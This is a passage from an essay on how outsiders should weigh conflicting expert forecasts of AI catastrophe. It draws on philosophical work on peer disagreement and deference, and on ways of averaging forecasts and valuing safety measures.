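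The method has worked in experiments. In one, researchers recruited 1,284 people online for ten forecasting tasks. Some were paid for accuracy, some for predicting what a team of superforecasters had said, and some had neither incentive. Those paid to predict the superforecasters were significantly more accurate than those with neither incentive. Lehmann notes that these participants may have thought the superforecasters knew much more than they themselves did, which would make predicting the superforecasters nearly the same as predicting the truth. A second experiment used the method to estimate how different policies would affect deaths from Covid.

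People can more easily guess what others will say about AI catastrophe because the tournament's medians are public. Someone paid to predict superforecasters' answers can start from 0.38% and adjust it slightly. Lehmann illustrates a related weakness with a game in which two players are rewarded for giving a picture the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx will write "lynx", because the other player probably can't tell which species it is. Someone who knows something unusual about AI would have the same reason to leave it out. Scoring people against a group's median weakens that incentive, but doesn't remove it when the group is unlikely to share the knowledge.

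Readers also have to remember what such forecasts measure. According to comments on its launch post for LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its report because it had presented panellists' predictions of what the panel would say as if they were probabilities of the events.

The two camps also disagree about whose forecasts are closest to the truth, and the organizer of a reciprocal contest has to choose which group's forecasts participants will predict. A concerned forecaster who privately believes the probability is 20% should answer about 0.4% if the prize depends on predicting superforecasters' answers, and about 3% if it depends on predicting AI experts' answers.

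## Whether disputed methods are a reason to distrust the experts

Someone who knows little about AI has the same problem as the organiser of a reciprocal contest: they have to decide whose forecasts to rely on. One argument says this outsider shouldn't rely on the most worried experts, because competent people dispute the way those experts reach their forecasts. It has four premises:

1. High expert forecasts of doom rest on multi-step theoretical arguments.
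2. Competent people dispute that such arguments can reliably support a forecast.
3. No standard that both sides accept settles the dispute.
4. Without such a standard, an outsider has no independent reason to trust the forecasts.

The conclusion is that the outsider should not defer to them.

To defer to an expert is to adopt the expert's conclusion because the expert holds it. The philosopher Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defines the extreme case exactly. A person who completely defers to an adviser about some claim H satisfies

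P(H, given that the adviser's probability for H is x) = x.

Someone who defers completely to a weather forecaster believes there is a 60% chance of rain whenever the forecaster says so. Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable, because if a forecaster were confident that it would rain eggplants, we would stop trusting the forecaster rather than believe the forecast. So if the conclusion is only that we shouldn't defer completely to the experts, hardly anyone would deny it. The more interesting claim is that their forecasts should count for little or nothing.

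### Who uses the method and who disputes it

The premise about theoretical arguments fits some high forecasts better than others. It fits the concerned group in the 2023 study, whose median forecast would have dropped from 25% to 2% after a solution to alignment that existed only on paper, and it fits Soares, who reached 77% by multiplying three claims. But a survey median of 3% or 5% doesn't reveal how the respondents reached their answers. Some may have compared AI with the arrival of humans among other animals, some may have extrapolated from the misbehaviour of present systems, and some may have copied their colleagues. An outsider who gives long theoretical arguments no weight could still take those medians seriously.

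The next premise is that competent people dispute the method. A concerned forecaster might deny this by saying that anyone who dismisses the arguments has shown poor judgment about AI. Christensen (2014), in *Disagreement and Public Controversy*, explains what is wrong with this reply. Suppose two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads and get $43 and $45. When they disagreed in the past, a calculator showed each of them right equally often. The one who got $43 can't dismiss the other on the grounds that the answer is $43, because that relies on the calculation in dispute. But a spectator at a music contest may discount a father's opinion that his own son played best, because the reason for doubting him, that parents tend to favor their own children, doesn't depend on how this boy played.

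By that test, the 2023 skeptics were competent, because they knew the concerned group's main arguments and most had good forecasting records. None of this depends on whether the arguments for doom are sound. Christensen adds that a group's disagreement is harder to explain away than one person's. If one friend insists that a familiar restaurant is on a different street, he may be joking or ill, but it would be ridiculous to suppose that everyone on the other side of a large dispute is joking or ill.

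Christensen also reports an argument, which he credits mainly to the philosopher Hilary Kornblith, that lasting disagreement among a method's users is evidence against the method. Philosophers have argued about the same questions for centuries without agreeing, so their methods are not a reliable way to reach the truth about them. Multi-step arguments about AI do badly by this standard. Carlsmith's first estimate was 5%, Soares's was 77%, and LeCun used a theoretical argument to reach almost zero.

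One can defend the method in principle by replying that these people put different numbers into it, just as two weather models given different inputs will disagree even if their arithmetic is sound. But this doesn't help an outsider, who sees only that the answer depends heavily on who is doing the reasoning.

### Whether the two sides need a standard in common

Outsiders can have reason to trust experts even when the two sides of a dispute share no standard for settling it, so the next step of the argument fails. One of Christensen's examples shows this. In a 2012 Gallup poll, 46% of Americans said that God created humans in roughly their present form within the last 10,000 years. Some of these people hold that science has no authority where it conflicts with scripture, so they share no standard with biologists that would settle the question. Few people would conclude from this that an outsider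 has no reason to trust biologists.

Christensen's explanation is that people should move towards an opponent's view only if they have a positive reason, independent of the dispute, to think the opponent is likely to be right. By the same reasoning, an outsider can trust one side even if the two sides don't agree on a standard, as long as the outsider has grounds of their own for doing so. In biology, those grounds could include vaccines that work. Anyone who argues against trusting the AI experts therefore has to show that outsiders have no comparable grounds for trusting them.

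In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly thinks that one side may have reasoned better, and that this matters even if the other side can't see it. Suppose two equally able people study the same evidence, which supports a probability of 20%. One arrives at 20% and the other at 80%. On what philosophers call the equal weight view, both should move to 50%. Kelly objects that this ignores the original evidence and counts only the two opinions about it. He thinks the better reasoner should usually move somewhat toward the other's estimate, but may stop well short of 50%.

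He thinks disagreement matters even when someone has reasoned well. In another of his examples, a mathematician finds a valid proof, but every colleague who examines it declares it unsound. The mathematician should become less confident, even though the colleagues are wrong, because reasoning correctly doesn't make anyone certain of having done so.

Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, defends the move to 50% for the person who started at 20%, because the other's opinion is a check on that person's thinking in a way their own opinion can't be. But he agrees with Kelly about a third person who looks at the same evidence. For this person, the opinions of 20% and 80% roughly cancel out, and the evidence pulls the answer below 50%.

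An outsider to the AI debate is in the position of a third person watching two others disagree. Christensen and Kelly differ on what the experts should do, but they agree that an outsider who can assess the evidence should use it to decide between them. Christensen makes an exception for cases where the experts are so far ahead that the outsider shouldn't try, and many people who ask about AI risk are in that situation. Kelly compares disagreement between people who have explained their reasons to opening up two thermometers that give different readings, but looking inside only helps someone who can recognise a broken thermometer.

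The experts may have trouble judging each other. Elga describes two friends, Ann and Beth, who are political opposites and disagree about abortion. Ann thinks Beth is also wrong about whether people have souls, when doctors may withhold treatment from dying infants, and how much rights matter in ethics. She therefore expects Beth to be wrong about abortion too, and doesn't have to give Beth's opinion equal weight. Elga argues that if Ann set aside her views on all these questions to rate Beth's judgment, she would lose so much of her outlook that there would no longer be any fact about how reliable she thinks Beth is.

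The two camps in the AI debate aren't quite this far apart. If they were, neither would have to move towards the other. In 2023, both thought that AI would probably surpass people at nearly all economically relevant work by 2100, and both trusted experiments. Elga says that people with this much common ground should usually give each other's opinions significant weight, so his view doesn't easily justify how little the camps moved. His view is of some help to outsiders, because they have formed fewer opinions about the surrounding questions and so have fewer to set aside when comparing the camps.

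### Five ways to choose between experts

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other. He compares the novice to a juror who didn't see the crime but can find out whether each witness was at the scene and has good eyesight. He considers five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, signs of bias and track records. If any of them favours one camp on AI, the premise that outsiders have no independent reason for trust is false.

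A novice can't check technical arguments directly, but can notice which experts answer objections and which ignore them. However, someone can debate well and still be wrong, and in the AI debate both camps have an answer to nearly every objection.

More than a third of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, and this agreement seems to favour taking the risk seriously. But agreement is weaker evidence when people don't reach their opinions independently. Kelly points out that if two people are certain to respond to the evidence in the same way, their agreement is one piece of evidence, not two.

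Selection can also produce agreement. Suppose 1,000 students read the case for AI risk, 100 find it convincing, and only those 100 become AI safety researchers. A survey of the field would find that everyone is worried, although 90% of the students were unconvinced. This kind of selection affects safety researchers more than AI researchers in general, most of whom entered the field for other reasons. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were also partly self-selected.

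Credentials are weak evidence that an expert can forecast AI catastrophe. A doctorate in machine learning shows that someone knows how AI systems work, and the title of superforecaster shows skill at short-run forecasting, but no institution certifies skill at forecasting extinction.

It is easy to find reasons to suspect both sides of bias. Safety researchers often depend on donors who worry about AI, and AI companies lose money if governments restrict them, though a company might also gain from making its products sound dangerously powerful. Christensen discusses a similar case in economics, the minimum wage. A supporter of a higher minimum wage can say that economists are well paid and so lean towards conclusions that suit the rich, while an opponent can say that universities prefer to hire liberals. Both explanations are plausible whatever a minimum wage actually does. But people tend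 to interpret evidence in favour of what they already believe, so Christensen thinks they will often overestimate how strong such reasons are. An outsider who finds the case for bias much more convincing against one camp has reason to check whether they already disagreed with that camp.

Track records are the most promising of the five, but the two groups in the 2022 tournament did about equally well overall. The experts did better on AI progress, but that is weak evidence that they are better at forecasting extinction.

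The premise that outsiders have no independent reason for trust is therefore too strong. The experts' better forecasts of AI progress and the large number of worried researchers are both reasons to take a high forecast more seriously than a stranger's guess. But these reasons are weak, and applying them takes some expertise. To use the track records, for example, a novice has to judge whether skill at predicting test scores indicates skill at predicting a takeover, and the camps disagree about that.

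### Cognitive islands

Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, explains why some fields are harder for outsiders to judge than others. A field is "obvious" if ordinary people can see whether its experts succeed. Anyone can tell whether an axe-thrower hits the target. Few people can follow an aeronautical engineer's calculations, but the public can see that planes rarely crash, so it has a reason to trust the profession and the licences it issues.

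Other fields are "subtle", meaning that only an expert can tell good work from bad. Particle physics is a plausible example, but outsiders can still trust it through its connection to nuclear engineering, an obvious field that relies on it, since everyone can see that reactors work. A cognitive island is a subtle field without any such connection, so only experts can recognise other experts. Nguyen suggests that morality and art may be islands.

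Building AI is an obvious field, since anyone can see that a chatbot answers questions well, while forecasting an AI catastrophe is a subtle one. If engineers had to use a theory of AI's goals to build systems that work, as nuclear engineers have to use particle physics, their success would give outsiders a reason to trust the theory. But they have built very capable systems without settling whether Yudkowsky's theory or his critics' is right, so their success doesn't favour either.

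If engineers could use a theory to predict which training methods would produce deceptive models, outsiders as well as experts would have reason to trust it. For now, forecasting catastrophe resembles what Nguyen calls a cognitive swamp, a field that outsiders can check in principle but only with great difficulty. Nguyen's example is high-end finance before the mortgage crash, which outsiders learned to distrust too late.

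Nguyen worries mainly about people choosing experts on an island, where they have to rely on their own judgment of the subject. A person with flawed judgment will tend to pick flawed experts, who then reinforce the flaws. This can happen even when everyone is careful and honest. An outsider who likes long theoretical arguments will probably pick Yudkowsky, and one who distrusts them will probably pick a superforecaster. Each will then hear good reasons to go on reasoning as before. Even the 2023 participants, who knew far more than most outsiders, expected to learn most from people like themselves changing their minds.

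Nguyen thinks people who already have fairly good judgment can use experts on an island to improve it, so he rejects some philosophers' conclusion that expert advice there is useless. But experts there can't fix judgment that is bad to begin with.

### The same argument against low forecasts

Anyone who accepts the four premises must also apply them to low forecasts. Many of these rest on reference classes and on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. Competent people dispute that this method works for AI, and the camps have no agreed standard for settling the dispute. If that is a reason not to defer to someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, it is equally a reason not to defer to someone who puts it at 0.12%.

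Disagreement among the users of a method, which counted against theoretical arguments, counts against the skeptics too. At the start of the 2023 study, their highest forecast was 30 million times their lowest, while the concerned group's highest was only 16 times its lowest. (In percentage points, the skeptics were much closer together.)

Distrusting the experts therefore doesn't justify a low estimate of the risk. If an unreliable person says that a bridge is dangerous, that isn't evidence that the bridge is safe. People who distrust the experts are left with whatever they believed before, which could be almost anything, since the public's median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5% or 1 in 15 million, depending on how the question was asked.

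A skeptic can reply that base rates deserve more trust than long theoretical arguments, because forecasters have used base rates successfully on many questions whose answers are now known, and nobody has a comparable record of forecasting from such arguments. This is the best reason for treating the two camps differently. But the record supports using base rates mainly where good reference classes exist, and the skeptics' main critics deny that AI has one. The record also doesn't support low forecasts that rest on theory, such as LeCun's.

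The four-premise argument also undermines itself. It assumes that outsiders should withhold trust from a method if competent people dispute it and no shared standard settles the matter. Philosophers dispute that principle and have no agreed way to settle their dispute, so by its own standard outsiders shouldn't trust it.

Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, found the same problem in conciliatory views, on which people should give ground when a trusted adviser disagrees. If someone holds such a view and a trusted adviser thinks people should stand firm, the view requires them to move towards the adviser's opinion. Elga's solution is for people to give ground on many subjects but make an exception for how to respond to disagreement.

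Kelly avoids this difficulty in *The epistemic significance of disagreement*. He held that disagreement isn't a good reason for doubt, so he didn't treat disagreement with that claim as a reason to doubt it. Christensen does face the difficulty, and told 3:16 AM in an interview that he was less confident in his view than he would be if all the excellent epistemologists agreed with it. He admitted that he was probably still more confident than the view allowed.

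A defender of the four-premise argument could also make Elga's exception. But if principles about trust can be exempt from the demand for a shared standard, a forecaster can ask why principles about evidence shouldn't be exempt too.

### The dispute over deferring to Yudkowsky

An outsider can use an expert as a source of arguments without adopting the expert's number. People in the effective altruism movement argued about this distinction after Garfinkel warned in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (2022) against giving Yudkowsky's forecasts too much weight. Garfinkel accepted that someone who hasn't studied the subject can reasonably defer to respected people. But he thought Yudkowsky had a mixed record of technological forecasts and tended to express dramatic views with too much confidence. Garfinkel's examples included Yudkowsky's early predictions that nanotechnology would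 soon cause extinction and that his own team could build human-level AI before 2010.

People also disagree about how good the forecasters' track records are. Garfinkel counted against Yudkowsky a view he had defended in a 2008 debate with Hanson, that AI progress would be sudden and concentrated in one place, and would need little computing power. One commenter thought that Hanson had done worse in that debate, but that both had done far better than most people who forecast technology.

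Other commenters agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident but disagreed about how to respond. One option is to give more weight to cautious, better-calibrated researchers, even if they have few new ideas. The other is to correct for his overconfidence and then take the corrected worldview seriously. Suppose, for example, that an outsider would give a claim 5% on their own, but Yudkowsky gives it 90%, and the outsider thinks his figures are typically twice as high as they should be. Correcting for the overconfidence gives 45%, while ignoring him gives 5%.

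Calibration scores can hide how useful such a person is. If only 45% of the claims he puts at 90% are true, his average logarithmic score on them is about −1.31. Someone who says 50% about everything scores −0.69, which is much better, but doesn't show anyone which claims to look at. Several people in the discussion thought the main value of deferring to original thinkers was learning which ideas deserve attention. There are too many to examine them all, so this helps even if one then sets the probability oneself.

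Someone who has to act also needs the expert's reasons. A donor choosing between technical research and work on regulation learns little from an estimate of 20%. The donor needs to know whether the expert expects that alignment will be too hard to solve or that companies won't bother to work on it.

Garfinkel later wrote that he should have either dropped his overall claim about how much people should defer to Yudkowsky or defended it more explicitly. His examples could show that the forecasts deserved less weight without showing how much less.

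An outsider who weighs the arguments still faces the dispute over method. Even if they find every step of a six-step case for AI catastrophe plausible, they have to decide how much a six-step case can show. But they can look into individual steps and will know which one to reconsider when news arrives, while someone who only copied an expert's estimate will have to wait for the expert to change it.

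### Averaging across methods

An outsider who can't choose between the camps might average their forecasts. For forecasts of 20% and 0.12%, the simple mean is about 10%. The geometric mean of the odds, which multiplies the two odds and takes the square root, gives about 1.7%. Which rule to use is another dispute over method, and each rule has a property the other lacks.

Suppose the outsider learns of a finding that both camps consider ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. The outsider could average the camps' forecasts and then update the average, or let each camp update its own forecast and then average the results.

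| | Simple mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Before the finding | 10% | 1.7% |
| Average first, then update | 53% | 15% |
| Update first, then average | 36% | 15% |
| Before the finding, if the skeptic says one in a billion | 10% | 0.0016% |

The geometric mean gives the same answer in either order. The simple mean does so only if the outsider also changes the weights. The finding was less surprising to the concerned camp, so it is evidence that this camp is the better guide. Shifting the weights from 50:50 to about 73:27 in that camp's favor makes both orders give 53%.

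The simple mean does better when an outcome has parts, because the averages for the parts always add up to the average for the whole. Suppose the concerned forecaster divides the 20% equally between extinction and permanent disempowerment, while the skeptic divides the 0.12% into 0.02% for extinction and 0.1% for disempowerment. The geometric mean of the odds gives 0.47% for extinction and 1.04% for disempowerment, which add up to about 1.5%, but it gives 1.7% when applied to the whole.

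The right way to average the two forecasts depends on why the camps disagree. If the outsider thinks one method is sound and the other worthless, but has no idea which is which, there is a 50% chance that the right forecast is 20% and a 50% chance that it is 0.12%, so the simple mean is correct. If both camps are using a reasonable method but making errors in their inputs, and those errors are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, the geometric mean makes more sense. The simple mean is the higher of the two, so a dispute about method favours a higher forecast than a dispute about inputs does.

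The average also depends on how the methods are counted. A skeptic could count technology scares, the Industrial Revolution and the survival of most species as three separate methods, each implying 0.12%. With four methods instead of two, the simple mean falls to 5% and the geometric mean to 0.45%, without any new evidence about AI.

### Policies that don't depend on the choice

Some decisions are the same whichever camp is right. Suppose the American government will spend up to $10 million to save one American life, and a safety measure would remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone. With 340 million Americans, a forecast of 0.12% implies about 408,000 expected American deaths. The measure would prevent about 41,000 of them, which would justify spending up to about $400 billion.

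| Forecast of catastrophe | Most the measure could be worth |
|---|---|
| 0.12% (skeptics) | $0.4 trillion |
| 1.7% (geometric mean of odds) | $5.8 trillion |
| 10% (simple mean) | $34 trillion |
| 20% (concerned group) | $68 trillion |

(These figures ignore the rest of the world and the fact that most of the deaths might be decades away.)

A measure that costs $10 billion is worth buying under any of these forecasts. One that costs $20 trillion, perhaps because it delays most of the economic benefits of AI, is worth buying under a forecast of 10% but not under one of 1.7%. If an official averaged the camps' forecasts, the choice of averaging rule would determine whether to buy it.

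Both camps could plausibly support testing AI systems for dangerous abilities. Testing costs relatively little, and the median skeptic in 2023 would have raised their forecast tenfold if evaluators had found such abilities. Both camps could also plausibly support securing AI systems against theft and misuse, since the skeptics worried more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own.

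The calculation assumes that the measure removes a tenth of the risk on either view, which won't always be true. Alignment work addresses nearly all of the extinction risk in the concerned group's forecast, but only about half of the risk in the skeptics' forecast. If it removed a tenth of the risk from misaligned AI, it would be worth about $200 billion on the skeptics' forecast instead of $400 billion, still far more than $10 billion. A disagreement about whether a measure helps at all is more serious. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. If they are right, a restriction would be a bad way to reduce the danger even if the forecast were 20%, and a higher forecast would strengthen the case against it.
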